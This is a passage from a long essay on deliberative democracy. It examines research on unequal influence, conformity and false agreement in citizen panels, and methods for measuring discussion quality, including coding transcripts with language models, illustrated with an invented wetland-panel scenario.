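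These results matter for symmetry because everyone in the experiment had the same formal right to speak. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, and similar women spoke more or less depending on who else was in the group and which voting rule it used, so we can't explain the pattern by saying that women have less to say. Karpowitz and colleagues also checked whether women stayed quiet because others had already expressed their view, and found that they spoke less whether or not most of the group shared it.

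After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. People who talked more got more votes. Where women were the minority, a woman came first or tied for first in 25 per cent of groups under unanimity and 13 per cent under majority rule. No lone woman came first under majority rule. Differences in speaking time accounted for an estimated 59 per cent of the combined effect of gender balance and voting rule on the gap in influence. But these votes measure reputation rather than uptake, since people may remember a confident speaker as influential even if he persuaded nobody.

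Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found a likely reason for the pattern in how people interrupted each other. When women were few and the group decided by majority rule, interruptions of women were negative on balance, and the women then lost influence in their own eyes and in others'. When the group had to decide unanimously, or included many women, the interruptions were positive on balance. A woman presumably says more when she is interrupted with "yes, exactly" than with "no, hang on".

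The experiment included only six to ten mixed groups for each combination, so the individual figures are rough, and the result for three women under majority rule didn't fit the researchers' prediction. They recruited only white, non-Hispanic people. Each group had five members, so none had equal numbers of men and women, and Karpowitz and colleagues say they don't know what happens in balanced groups. An organiser who draws lots separately for each sex will often seat six of each.

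### Whose reasons, and whose opinions?

EuroPolis, a deliberative poll held in Brussels in May 2009, brought together citizens from across the European Union, who spoke through interpreters. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, scored the recorded discussions on measures including how well people justified their views, whether they appealed to the common good and how respectfully they treated others. Some participants did well on all the measures, which critics had doubted was possible. But working-class participants were less likely to make high-quality contributions. Participants changed their opinions more often when the discussion included reasoned justification.

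The last finding supports Habermas, since it suggests that reasons had some effect. Combined with the finding about class, it also suggests that groups less practised at reasoned justification may have less influence, even when everybody is listening in good faith. Young would probably object that the scores reward a middle-class way of talking, so a working-class speaker can score poorly even when making a good point. Gerber and colleagues discuss this kind of criticism and include respect and empathy among the qualities that matter in a discussion. They also treat the ability to deliberate as something everyone can develop, which fits Abizadeh's demand for equal chances to learn.

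*Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people's selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments, and finds that the association varies with how argument quality is defined. So a researcher who finds that good arguments persuaded a group should also say by whose standard they were good. Even then, the group might have accepted the cleaner's argument only after the surveyor adopted it.

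The largest body of evidence on opinions comes from 21 deliberative polls in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere, which involved 5,736 people in 372 small groups of about fifteen. The analysts, some of whom had developed the method, looked at 2,601 cases, each covering one group's views on one issue. They measured how often "domination" occurred, meaning that a group's average opinion moved towards the initial view of its more advantaged members, defined as those who were male, better educated or more affluent.

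Suppose 0 means "drain the marsh" and 1 means "keep it". A group's average starts at 0.60, and the average among its richer members starts at 0.80. If the whole group's average ends at 0.65, it has moved 0.05 towards the richer members' view. If it ends at 0.55, it has moved 0.05 away.

Between 44.7 and 48.5 per cent of groups moved towards their advantaged members' views, depending on the kind of advantage. If advantaged people usually got their way, most groups should have done so. The average movement was tiny, from 0.008 towards men's initial views to 0.015 away from the views of people with all three advantages. A group of twenty would move by 0.015 if three members each lowered their score by a tenth of the scale. Groups moved this little even though individuals did change their minds, with the average participant moving by about a fifth of the scale.

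The analysts also looked for two other effects that critics expect from group discussion. Members' views moved closer together (homogenization) in 59.5 per cent of cases, but usually only slightly. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme (polarization) in 45.4 per cent, so moving towards the middle was a little more common.

Siu similarly concludes that inequalities in skill and status don't become inequalities of influence when organisers structure the deliberation to put people on a more equal footing. This is strong evidence against the claim that discussion inevitably delivers the opinions of the privileged. It doesn't refute Karpowitz and colleagues, who measured something else in groups without moderators, or Sanders, because a group's average opinion can stay the same while everyone ignores the cleaner. And if poorer participants have already absorbed richer people's views before they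 arrive, a questionnaire given before the discussion will record those views as their own.

The results also don't transfer easily to a panel that has to agree on a sentence. Deliberative polls don't ask people to reach a collective decision, and moderators discourage shows of hands. Participants give their final opinions in an anonymous questionnaire, which removes much of the pressure to conform. The river authority's panels have to produce a common answer, and some do so by a show of hands.

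### What can organisers do about it?

Deliberative polls combine small groups with trained moderators and balanced briefing papers, among other things. The combination seems to work, at least for opinions, but these results don't show how much each part contributes. Small groups clearly aren't enough by themselves, because in Karpowitz and colleagues' experiment a lone woman in a group of five could still end up with 13 per cent of the speaking time.

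Facilitation is the usual remedy, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect because it is tested together with other measures. Karpowitz and colleagues point out that moderators often try to get every view aired without trying to give disadvantaged people equal time or influence. A moderator who has heard "the drains back up" from the surveyor may think she has dealt with the drains. A better one would say, "That's what Mrs Hall told us ten minutes ago," which takes almost no time and gives the cleaner credit for her argument.

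Organisers can also have people speak in turn. This gives everyone a chance to speak and should reduce hostile interruptions, which the findings of Mendelberg and colleagues suggest would help. But if the chair gives each person five minutes, speaking time will be equal in every meeting, even one where half the panel looks at their phones while the cleaner speaks. An assessor then needs to look at whether others take up what each person says, instead of how long each person speaks.

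Separate meetings for people with less power have some experimental support. In an experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues, women in all-female groups talked longer than women in mixed groups with a female majority, while men gained nothing significant from meeting without women. Fraser also favoured separate spaces, where people can work out what they want to say before they face everybody else. But Pellizzoni warns that separation can strengthen power inside each group, because outsiders no longer have standing to criticise its rules. If the tenants meet alone, the loudest tenant may speak for all of them, and somebody still has to put their objections to the landlord.

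The European project EU-CIEMBLY is testing some of these ideas in three pilot citizens' assemblies, according to *Wie echte Inklusion in Bürgerversammlungen Realität wird* (2026) from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. In the pilot in Colchester, England, which ended in early 2026, the communities affected helped set the agenda from the beginning. A national pilot focuses on recruitment and the choice of topics, with attention to people who face several disadvantages at once, such as disability and migrant status. A third pilot gives people across Europe with insecure housing a space of their own. Facilitators learn to value different ways of communicating and to notice who has power in the room, including themselves. These measures directly address the critics' complaints and look promising, but CORDIS gives no figures on who spoke or whose arguments succeeded.

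Young and Sanders wanted discussions to make room for testimony and stories, which Young meant as an addition to argument. The case for stories is strongest when they contain information that nobody else has. A tenant who describes wiping mould off his son's wall every morning gives the panel a fact about the cottages and a reason to care about it, and the others can ask whether the neighbours have the same problem. The evidence is thin, however. Gerber and colleagues found that reasoned justification is associated with changes of opinion, but their results don't show whether stories would have done as well. A gifted storyteller can also mislead a panel, and the best storyteller in the room may be the surveyor. Storytelling therefore works better if others are free to question the stories, though they may need to do it gently.

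The voting rule has the most direct experimental support of all these remedies, and changing it requires no extra resources. Karpowitz and colleagues recommend unanimity where men outnumber women, and majority rule where women are a large majority. But unanimity can both help and hinder a panel that wants a reasoned consensus. It encourages members to listen to a lone dissenter, but Karpowitz and colleagues acknowledge that it may also lead them to press her to give in.

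## Does the pressure to agree produce false agreement?

People may also give in without anyone pressing them. Suppose the river authority convenes panel F. No member rents from another, everyone has had a turn to speak, and the chair would like a unanimous report by half past five. At ten past five, she reads out "the wetland should be kept" and asks if everyone is happy with it. Nobody answers, so she records that the panel agreed.

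### Why people say yes when they disagree

*Consensus And Power. The Facts Of Democracy* (2002), a conference paper on Rawls and Habermas, lists several ways to impose a consensus: insincere rhetoric, manipulation, deception, and shutting out speakers or arguments. Nobody on panel F did any of this, but the panel's silence could still hide much disagreement.

Some members may be misrepresenting their views on purpose. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). On his account, someone deciding what to say in public considers how much her words will affect the outcome, what other people will think of her, and how much she minds hiding her real opinion. If she thinks she can't change the outcome, even mild disapproval may keep her quiet. She then keeps her reasons to herself as well, and Kuran thought this did lasting damage because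 other people form their opinions without hearing them. The ten members of panel C who never heard about the damp formed their opinions this way.

Members can also misjudge one another. In pluralistic ignorance, most people in a group privately reject a view, but each believes that the others hold it. Seven of panel F's twelve members might doubt that the wetland is worth the money, but each might see that the others look calm and conclude that no one else has doubts. This can happen even if nobody disapproves of dissent, and one person saying "I'm not sure, actually" might be enough to end it.

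The chair's question made such doubts easy to miss. The French sociologist Philippe Urfalino has studied what he calls the rule of non-opposition, under which somebody puts forward a proposal that seems to have general support, asks for objections, and treats it as decided if there are none. This differs from a unanimous vote because nobody counts the people in favour. A member may let the proposal through because she agrees with it, but also because she has no opinion, thinks the others know more, or doesn't consider her objection worth prolonging the meeting. The rule is often sensible, because voting on every detail would take too long. It becomes misleading when nobody objects and the chair reports that everybody agrees.

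Fatigue adds to the problem, because an objection is more of a burden on everyone late in the day. Vague wording can produce false agreement even when everyone sincerely endorses the sentence. If panel F can't decide whether to keep the wetland, a member may suggest "the wetland should be managed responsibly", which farmers and birdwatchers can both sign. In what Sunstein calls incompletely theorized agreements, people at least agree on what to do, even if they don't agree on why. The chair could check whether the panel has agreed on that much by asking what the wetland sentence rules out.

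### How far do people go along with a majority?

In the 1950s, the American psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Several of his accomplices had already given the same wrong answer in front of them. The subjects gave that answer too in 36.8 per cent of such trials.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern and analysed the answers of 202 participants. Each sat in a row with five accomplices and answered fifth. Participants gave the wrong answer 33 per cent of the time when the accomplices were wrong, and almost never when the accomplices were right. In a second group, Franzen and Mader paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and the error rate was 25 per cent.

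They then asked five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. The accomplices said yes in front of some participants and no in front of others. When the accomplices said yes to giving trade unions more power, 72 per cent of participants did too, compared with 29 per cent when the accomplices said no. Across the five questions, the gap averaged 38 percentage points.

The 38 per cent figure compares two groups under opposite pressures, with no third group that answered alone, so it doesn't show that 38 per cent of people abandon their political convictions in company. Franzen and Mader also acknowledge that their participants may rarely have thought about these questions. But the participants were strangers with nothing to fear from one another, and neighbours on a panel may feel more pressure. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a 2019 Bosnian replication in which people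 conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

Franzen and Mader didn't ask participants for their political opinions again in private, so we can't tell how many believed what they said. Psychologists distinguish normative conformity, in which people go along to be accepted, from informational conformity, in which they take the majority's answer as evidence. Normative conformity produces false agreement. With informational conformity, people believe what they say, but their reason is how many others said it, so Habermas wouldn't count that as a reasoned consensus either.

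Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, used a secret ballot to check what people believed. Their participants, nearly all students at Pennsylvania State University, considered whether the university should have fired its revered football coach, Joe Paterno, after the police arrested one of his former assistants for child sexual abuse. Each of 34 participants joined a group whose other two to four members were all working with the researchers. After the participant gave an opinion, the others argued for the opposite view for at least half an hour, and the participant then filled in an anonymous ballot. Another 24 participants read the same information and a summary of the arguments on their own.

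Eight per cent of the readers changed their opinion, compared with 38 per cent of those in the discussions. Mallinson and Hatemi also had observers watch videos of the discussions and judge whether each participant had changed position aloud.

| | Changed on the secret ballot | Didn't change on the secret ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Changed aloud | 33% | 10% |
| Didn't change aloud | 10% | 47% |

(The left-hand column adds up to 43 per cent rather than 38, a difference of one or two people.)

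About three quarters of those who gave way aloud had also changed their answer in private. Some disagreement was also false. One participant told the experimenter that he agreed with the group but refused to say so in front of them.

The numbers are small, since 10 per cent of 34 is three or four people, and 16 of the participants came from a pilot without random assignment. The ballot also doesn't show why people changed their minds. Mallinson and Hatemi attribute most of the effect to social pressure, and 47 per cent of those in the discussions volunteered that they had felt pressured or intimidated. But an accomplice can answer a doubt that a participant has just raised, which a written summary can't, so better argument may explain some of the difference between the groups.

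### Moral judgements before and after a group decides

A football coach's dismissal is partly a question of fact, but Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) studied moral judgements, without using accomplices, in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*. The details below come from Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021).

In the first experiment, 73 people met in Munich in 16 groups of four or five. They read 16 stories in which somebody breaks a moral rule for the greater good, for example by lying to collect money for people in need. Each person privately rated how acceptable the act was, from 1 to 7. The groups then discussed eight of the stories, for three minutes each, and had to agree on a rating. Finally, everyone privately rated all 16 stories again.

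The groups found the rule-breaking more acceptable than their members had before the discussion. But the members' later private ratings were no different, on average, from their first ones, even for the stories they had discussed. The members had apparently agreed to judgments they didn't go on to hold.

The second experiment, with 70 people in 15 groups on Zoom, gave a less clear result. The average rating rose from 3.87 in private to 4.11 in the groups, then fell to 4.01 when people rated in private again. The rise was statistically significant but the fall wasn't, so this experiment doesn't show that people went back on what they had agreed.

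Keshmirian proposes that people find it less stressful to approve of breaking a rule when they are in a group. Participants did report less anxiety after the group stage than after the first private stage. But they reported the least anxiety after the final private stage, so if this were the reason, their final approval ratings should have been at least as high as the groups'. Keshmirian suggests that the calm carried over from the discussion, but then it's unclear why the higher approval didn't last too.

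A follow-up, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used a mathematical model to separate three possible causes of the difference between groups and individuals. It found that groups respond more strongly to the consequences of an action, but are no less concerned about moral rules and no less reluctant to act. This fits the idea that discussion draws people's attention to outcomes, which good arguments could do, but it doesn't explain why the effect would wear off when people are alone.

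The differences were also small, at about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale in the second experiment. An unchanged average doesn't mean nobody changed their mind, because some people may have moved up while others moved down.

Keshmirian's groups had to produce a joint rating, but those in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) were allowed to disagree. The experiment involved audience members at two public events, in 1,096 groups of three in Buenos Aires and 194 in Vancouver. People first rated, from 0 to 10, how acceptable they found certain actions, such as a couple's decision to end a pregnancy in the twentieth week. Each group then had up to two minutes to agree on a number, or could write an X if it didn't agree. The organisers told the groups that there was no advantage or disadvantage in agreeing. Judging by the number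 of ratings in the analysis, about 73 per cent of the debates in Buenos Aires ended in agreement.

The Buenos Aires audience then rated the actions privately again. Among people who had started with extreme ratings, 45.5 per cent changed them, compared with 12.8 per cent in a control group of 98 students who answered twice without discussion. People at one end of the scale moved towards the initial view of the person at the other end, but only in groups that agreed. Agreement therefore went together with changes in people's private ratings.

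That counts against dismissing these agreements as false, but it doesn't make them reasoned. Groups agreed more often when the person in the middle was confident and the people at the extremes weren't, and the middle person's view had the most weight in the group's number. Navajas and colleagues call this mediation. The middle person may have seen what was right in both other views, or she may just have sounded sure of herself. Three people who start at 0, 5 and 10 and write down 5 may also have split the difference, which is a compromise they all accepted openly.

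The two teams used different stories, group sizes and time limits, so we can't attribute the difference in their results to whether groups were free to disagree. To test whether that freedom makes people more likely to stand by an agreement, someone would have to assign similar groups at random, require some to agree and allow the others to disagree, and then ask everyone again in private.

### Can a unanimity rule discourage honesty?

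Requiring unanimity seems a natural way to protect dissenters, and in the experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues it brought outnumbered women closer to an equal share of the talking. But David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen, in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006), proved that it can also give people a reason to mislead one another. Their argument goes roughly like this:

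1. Each member of a group knows something that the others don't. Each also has their own standard for how much evidence they need before supporting a change.
2. Everybody reports what they know, and then they vote. If anyone votes no, things stay as they are.
3. A member's report makes a difference only if it changes somebody else's vote.
4. A member who is easier to convince than the others can exaggerate the case for the change to win them over.
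5. She takes no risk by doing this. If the other reports turn out to be so bad that she no longer wants the change, she can vote no and block it.

Under a unanimity rule, everyone will report honestly only if they all know that they would always want the same thing given the same facts. Under majority rule, exaggerating can be risky, because the others may believe the exaggeration and outvote the person who made it.

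In an invented example, Ana and two other residents each investigate one aspect of the wetland, and each finding is either favourable or unfavourable to keeping it. Before they start, the evidence is equally likely to favour either side, and each investigation gives the right answer three times in four. "Easy" members will endorse the wetland if at least one of the three findings is favourable, while "strict" members need at least two. Ana is easy. She doesn't know which type the other two are, and each is equally likely to be easy or strict.

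Ana's own finding is unfavourable. Should she report it as favourable? The table shows what she could expect in 64 such meetings.

| The other two findings | Meetings | Effect of Ana's lie under unanimity | Effect of Ana's lie under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 12 | None | None |
| One of each | 24 | Gets her the result she wants in 18 more meetings | Gets her the result she wants in 6 more meetings |
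| Both unfavourable | 28 | None, because she votes no | Gets her a result she doesn't want in 7 meetings |

Under unanimity, lying helps Ana in 18 meetings and never hurts her. Under majority rule, it helps her in 6 and hurts her in 7, when two easy members believe her and outvote her. If she minds both kinds of wrong result equally, telling the truth is slightly better for her under majority rule. With these figures, the other members also do better by being honest under that rule.

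Majority rule doesn't always have this advantage. If Ana knew that the other two were strict, she could lie safely under either rule, since they would never endorse the wetland on her finding alone. Austen-Smith and Feddersen show that everyone will report honestly only if people are uncertain about one another's preferences.

The model also assumes that nobody can check a report, that people don't mind lying, and that they work out their interests fairly carefully. On a real panel, somebody may ask to see Ana's figures, and she has to live near the other members afterwards. When Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) let groups talk before voting in a laboratory, participants consistently revealed their private information, and the voting rule made much less difference than it did without discussion. The model is therefore more useful as a warning about claims that nobody can verify, such as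 "everyone on my street wants to keep it", than as a prediction that many members of unanimous panels are lying.

If Ana isn't caught, the others will vote yes sincerely, but for a reason that is false, so a secret ballot wouldn't reveal anything wrong.

### Should groups aim at consensus at all?

The experiments and the model concern how groups try to agree, whereas Mouffe rejects the aim itself. She is one of the theorists called agonists, from the Greek word for a contest. In her view, political decisions often require choosing between alternatives that nobody can reconcile, so every settlement excludes something and reflects who had the power to exclude it. Calling such a settlement a rational consensus, she argues, hides the exclusion and makes the losers seem unreasonable.

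Mouffe wants opponents to treat one another as adversaries rather than enemies. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require. On panel F, she would presumably prefer a report that read "seven of us would keep the wetland and five would drain it, and here is what we are fighting about".

Defenders of Habermas can accept much of this. They also object when a group presents a result of power as a result of argument, and the conditions of discussion are meant to expose this. They can add that the adversaries in Mouffe's theory need rules that let the weaker side speak, and that both sides have to accept these rules. Habermas also allowed groups to decide by majority vote. He regarded such a vote as a pause in a discussion that the minority can reopen, so his theory doesn't require discussion to continue until everyone agrees. Other theorists of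 deliberation aim only for a meta-consensus, in which people accept one another's values or options as legitimate without agreeing on what to choose.

*Consensus And Power. The Facts Of Democracy* argues that examining and criticising another citizen's arguments treats her as capable of sound judgement, which merely tolerating her opinion may not do. This seems right about trying to convince people, but it doesn't justify a chair who wants everyone convinced by the end of the meeting.

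Mouffe's objection is strongest where some people will lose whatever the group decides. If the town keeps the wetland, the farmers can't drain it, however the agreement is worded. But she goes too far if she means every agreement hides a defeat. The members of panel A who arrived wanting the land drained changed their minds because of the flood records, and it would be condescending to tell them they had lost.

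In *The Consensus Paradox* (2014), Henrik Friberg-Fernros and Johan Karlsson Schaffer argue that even a genuine consensus can undermine the kind of discussion that produced it. People work hardest at finding reasons, and at testing other people's, when somebody disagrees with them. Once everyone agrees, they have little motive to continue, so they may stop looking for mistakes and forget why they reached their conclusion.

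One answer is that people can't argue about everything at once, and settling one question lets them turn to another. Scientists agree on a great deal and still find plenty to argue about. New evidence or a new member can also restart a discussion. But the worry is reasonable for a question that is likely to come back, as the wetland question will when the next flood survey arrives. The panel could write down the best arguments against its conclusion and set a date to reconsider them. A false agreement is worse in this respect because it ends the argument before anyone has heard the objections people kept to themselves.

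### Asking people privately before and after

An organiser can look for false agreement by asking the same question three times, first on a secret ballot before the discussion, then aloud at the end, and then on another secret ballot afterwards. Keshmirian and her co-authors did something similar with their ratings. Suppose the river authority tries this with panel F and with another panel of twelve, panel G. The invented figures show how many members support keeping the wetland.

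| | Private support before | Public support | Private support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel F | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| Panel G | 5 | 12 | 11 |

Both panels started from the same position and ended up unanimous in public. On panel G, at least six people changed their private views, and only one person publicly supported a view she doesn't hold, so the discussion seems to have persuaded people. On panel F, six people, half the panel, said yes in public to keeping the wetland and no in private, so an official shouldn't report that the panel thinks the town should keep it.

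Panel F's six dissenters may have consented because they thought the panel ought to submit a clear report and that they had lost the argument fairly, not out of fear or deceit. In *Deliberative Voting* (2014), Alfred Moore and Kieran O'Doherty argue that people in a consensus process can accept a statement as the group's position without personally believing it. They propose a vote after the discussion to clarify what people are consenting to. This vote adds to the discussion instead of replacing it, since it can reveal disagreement that silence would have hidden and give dissenters a chance to explain themselves.

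The authority could apply this idea by asking two questions on the final ballot: "Do you think the wetland should be kept?" and "Are you willing for the panel to submit this statement?" If panel F's six dissenters answer no and then yes, they have agreed to the report but not to the judgement, and the authority can say so. If they answer no to both, their public agreement was false, and the chair should reopen the discussion. She could begin by reading out the totals, so that the six at least learn they aren't alone.

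The ballots should carry a code that each member chooses, so that the organiser can match each member's ballots without knowing whose they are. Otherwise the totals may hide how many people changed their minds. Panel F's private support rose from 5 to 6, which could mean that one person changed her mind or that eleven did, with five withdrawing their support and six giving it. On panel G, between six and eight people must have changed their minds.

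Even with matched ballots, the check can't show why anyone changed their vote. Panel G's converts may have found the flood argument convincing, trusted a confident neighbour or believed a false report from someone like Ana. The check can't detect vague wording either, since twelve people may support "keeping" the wetland on all three occasions and mean different things by it. The organiser has to ask people for their reasons and for an example of what the statement would forbid.

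People may also answer falsely if they doubt that the ballots are private. A tenant who suspects that his landlord will recognise his handwriting may give the same false answer three times. Someone who has just said yes in front of eleven people may also write yes a few minutes later to avoid feeling like a hypocrite. Repeating the last ballot after a month would help with this second problem, but if a member has changed her mind back by then, the reason may be conversations with her neighbours rather than an earlier false yes.

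## How is the quality of a real discussion measured?

The river authority could learn from secret ballots that panel G's members stand by their vote, but not what persuaded them. To find out more, researchers have assessed how organisers run a discussion, scored what people say in it, and asked people privately how their reasons fit their choices.

### Assessing how organisers run a discussion

Thomas Webler, an American researcher on public participation, opens *"Right" Discourse in Citizen Participation* (1995) by describing almost three and a half hours he spent in a heated meeting with residents about a landfill. In the car park afterwards, a state official told him the project had been "a complete failure" because nobody would now be able to site a landfill in that part of the state.

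The official judged the meeting by whether he got his landfill. Webler proposed judging the discussion itself by two criteria, fairness and competence, which he derived from Habermas's ideal speech situation. Fairness is about people's chances to attend, raise points, join in the discussion and take part in the decision. Competence is about whether the group reaches the best understanding it can from what its members could reasonably know at the time. This requires access to information and sound ways of settling disputes about it.

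Fairness is largely the symmetry condition plus a say in the decision. Habermas's four equal chances don't cover competence, which matters because equal chances to speak are little help if nobody in the room can read a flood model. The panel of 1850 that blamed marsh fever on bad air could still count as competent, because nobody had better information at the time.

These criteria work less well for reciprocity. If an assessor didn't ask who owned the cottages, she could tick every opportunity on her list for panel C.

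Webler and Tuler (2000), in *Fairness and Competence in Citizen Participation*, asked people who had taken part in making forest policy what they considered a good process. They drew up criteria from the answers and compared them with the theory's criteria, which are based on Habermas. They found both strengths and shortcomings in the theory.

This is a sensible check, because a theorist may overlook things that matter a great deal in a village hall meeting. But it works better for adding criteria than for removing them. The ten members of panel C who weren't tenants might call their process excellent, but probably none of them would think to list protection from landlords as a criterion.

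Webler (2025) has since broadened the approach in *Legitimacy in Practice*, which reviews frameworks ranging from Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens get, to recent guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. He sorts the criteria into input legitimacy (preparing a process), process legitimacy (conducting it) and outcome legitimacy (producing results). The criteria include inclusiveness and procedural fairness, as well as a clear purpose and a commitment from the agency in charge.

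The last two matter to people who give up a weekend to discuss the marsh, but they don't help us tell a consensus from a compromise. The river authority can be just as clear about its purpose and as committed to acting on the result when that result is a bargain with the farmers.

### Scoring what people say

The Discourse Quality Index applies Habermas's ideas to individual speeches. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues developed it for parliamentary debates in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003), but hoped others would use it more widely. Coders read a transcript and look for demands, meaning proposals about what people should or shouldn't decide. They ignore speeches that contain no demand and score the others in seven categories.

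Suppose a member of a wetland panel says:

"It's fair of Mr Price to ask us to drain the marsh, and he's right that the farms lose money while it's there. But we should keep it, because it soaks up the winter water, and without it the lower streets would flood. The people there can least afford that. Let the farmers graze the dry edge in summer."

A coder might score her as follows.

| Category | Scale | Score | Why |
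|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 to 1 | 1 | Nobody interrupts her in a way she complains about. |
| Level of justification | 0 (no reason) to 3 (two complete justifications) | 2 | She gives one complete justification, from the marsh to the dry streets. |
| Content of justification | 0 (group interests), 1 (neutral), 2a (greatest good of the greatest number), 2b (helping the least advantaged) | 0 and 2b | She mentions the farmers' interests and also the people who can least afford a flood. A speech can receive several of these codes. |
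| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0 to 2 | 1 | She says nothing explicitly good or bad about the residents of the lower streets. |
| Respect for other people's demands | 0 to 2 | 2 | She calls Mr Price's demand fair. |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 (ignores them) to 3 (values them) | 3 | She says he is right about the money. |
| Constructive politics | 0 (sticks to a position) to 2 (proposes a solution that fits the agenda) | 2 | She offers summer grazing. |

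To test the index, two of its creators separately coded a debate about women in the British House of Commons on 27 February 1998. They identified 56 relevant speeches and made nine judgements about each, including three about the content of its justification. They agreed on 461 of the 504 judgements, or 91.5 per cent.

That figure makes the coding look a little more reliable than it was. In three of the nine judgements, all 56 speeches got the same code, because no speaker complained about interruptions, every speaker mentioned a group's interests, and none proposed a middle way. On the other six, the coders agreed 87 per cent of the time. On the level of justification, which matters most for finding out whether reasons had any influence, they agreed on 73 per cent of the speeches. This is respectable, though people who hadn't designed the categories might agree less often.

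Agreement between coders also doesn't show that they are measuring the right thing, as Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Conclusion and research outlook*. Two coders could agree perfectly on the number of adjectives in each speech without measuring the quality of the discussion. Bächtiger and Lindell add that research on deliberation hasn't produced threshold values for high and low quality, so they use a best-practice case as a benchmark. The river authority therefore can't judge from an average score alone whether a panel argued well enough.

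The index mainly covers the chance to assert and challenge, and it covers even this incompletely. Coders would leave out the panel E cleaner's remark about the drains, because she didn't propose anything. If the surveyor later said, "We should keep the marsh, because the drains back up", they would score his speech and credit him with the justification. They would have nothing to score for panel C's tenants, who didn't speak. Steenbergen and colleagues recognise that people outside parliaments face greater obstacles to participation, and that researchers would need extra categories to record these obstacles.

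Steenbergen and colleagues deliberately left out sincerity, although they consider it part of Habermas's theory. To score it, a coder would have to compare what a speaker says he wants with what he really wants, which nobody can observe. Coders would be guessing at his motives, and their guesses might be systematically wrong, for instance if they distrust landowners. Because sincerity isn't scored, the landowner who praises the bitterns while planning holiday lodges could receive full marks. The researchers suggest that coders write down their impressions of sincerity without scoring them.

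A skilled speaker can also score well on respect with little effort, because one positive remark about a counterargument earns the highest score, even if the speaker attacks it in the next sentence. In the test debate, a minister got this score for saying that an opponent had raised "an important issue" and that it was under review. She may well have meant it, but politicians also say this when they want to move on.

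Low scores are more informative than high ones. If nobody on a panel gives a reason or responds to an objection, its members are very unlikely to have convinced one another by argument during the meeting. If they all score well, they may have convinced one another or may simply have been polite.

### Coding with language models

Coding by hand takes so long that researchers have tried to automate it. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) reviews several attempts. DelibAnalysis (Fournier-Tombs and Di Marzo Serugendo, 2019) used comments that people had labelled to predict the quality of other online discussions. AQuA (Behrendt et al., 2024) uses a language model with a separate add-on to score each quality of a comment, such as rationality, respect or storytelling. It combines the scores into one, giving more weight to qualities that correlate with experts' judgements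 of the whole comment.

Newer language models make it practical to look for a wider range of qualities. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Puschmann and colleagues (2026) compared several models that anyone can download and chose one that balanced accuracy against size and the computing power it needed. They used it to code 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on the social network X. Besides civility and rationality, they looked for emotion and storytelling, which Young had accused Habermas's followers of neglecting. They found that the models could recognise these features reliably, even though they are often rare and tend to be expressed indirectly.

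Public speakers mostly wrote civil, rational and constructive comments and appealed to the common good. Other users were more often uncivil, humorous or negative in their emotions, but they also engaged with one another more. Someone who judged these comments only by civility and justification would rate the public speakers higher and miss that the other users replied more. A discussion needs engagement as well as civility and justification, and a single total score would hide this difference between the groups.

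Automated coding would let the river authority score every table at a large assembly instead of a sample. But a model that reads a transcript has no more evidence of sincerity than a human coder, and it can't score what the tenants didn't say. Agreement among models isn't much reassurance either. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) cites work by Song, Zheng and Xu in which models acting as judges agreed about superficial features but missed the substance.

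### Agreeing about what matters

The remaining approach looks at what people think after the discussion. The political scientists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek (2007) didn't expect good discussions to produce consensus. They looked instead for meta-consensus, of which they distinguished three kinds:

- Normative meta-consensus is agreement on which values are legitimate. A birdwatcher may accept that a farmer's livelihood matters, even if she would put the bitterns first.
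- Epistemic meta-consensus is agreement on which beliefs are credible and relevant. The members may accept that both the flood records and the damp in the cottages bear on the decision, although they disagree about how bad the next flood will be.
- Preference meta-consensus is agreement on which options are acceptable to consider. They may all be willing to discuss draining half the marsh but not evicting the people in the lower streets.

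A panel could have all three and still split seven to five on whether to keep the wetland. But a meta-consensus can be false for the same reasons as any other agreement. If the landlord's presence in the room leads everybody on a panel to accept that damp cottages are irrelevant, their meta-consensus is worth no more than panel C's vote.

### Do people's choices fit their reasons?

Niemeyer and Dryzek also expected a good discussion to bring people's choices into line with their reasons. People who care about the same things and believe the same facts should usually want similar outcomes, and people who want very different outcomes should be able to trace this to different values or beliefs.

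In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure called the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after a discussion, each participant privately sorts about 20 to 40 statements, known as considerations, from "most agree" to "most disagree", and also ranks a handful of policy options. Researchers then calculate two correlations for every pair of participants, one for the statements and one for the options. A correlation of 1 means the two people put everything in the same order, and −1 means they put it in opposite orders.

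If the two correlations are equal, the pair is perfectly consistent. Niemeyer and colleagues plot each pair as a point on a graph and measure its distance from the line where the correlations are equal. As Flechtner writes out the formula in *The Deliberative Deficit*, it amounts to this:

DRI = 1 − 2 × the average gap between a pair's two correlations

The index is 1 if the correlations match for every pair, and 0 if they differ by 0.5 on average. Flechtner gives −1 as the minimum, but under the formula two people with identical reasons and opposite preferences would score −3.

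In an invented example with only five statements and four options, Ellen lives in the lower streets, Tom runs a shop, and Ruth farms next to the marsh. The table shows how each of them ranks the statements and the options before the discussion, where 1 is the statement they agree with most or the option they like best.

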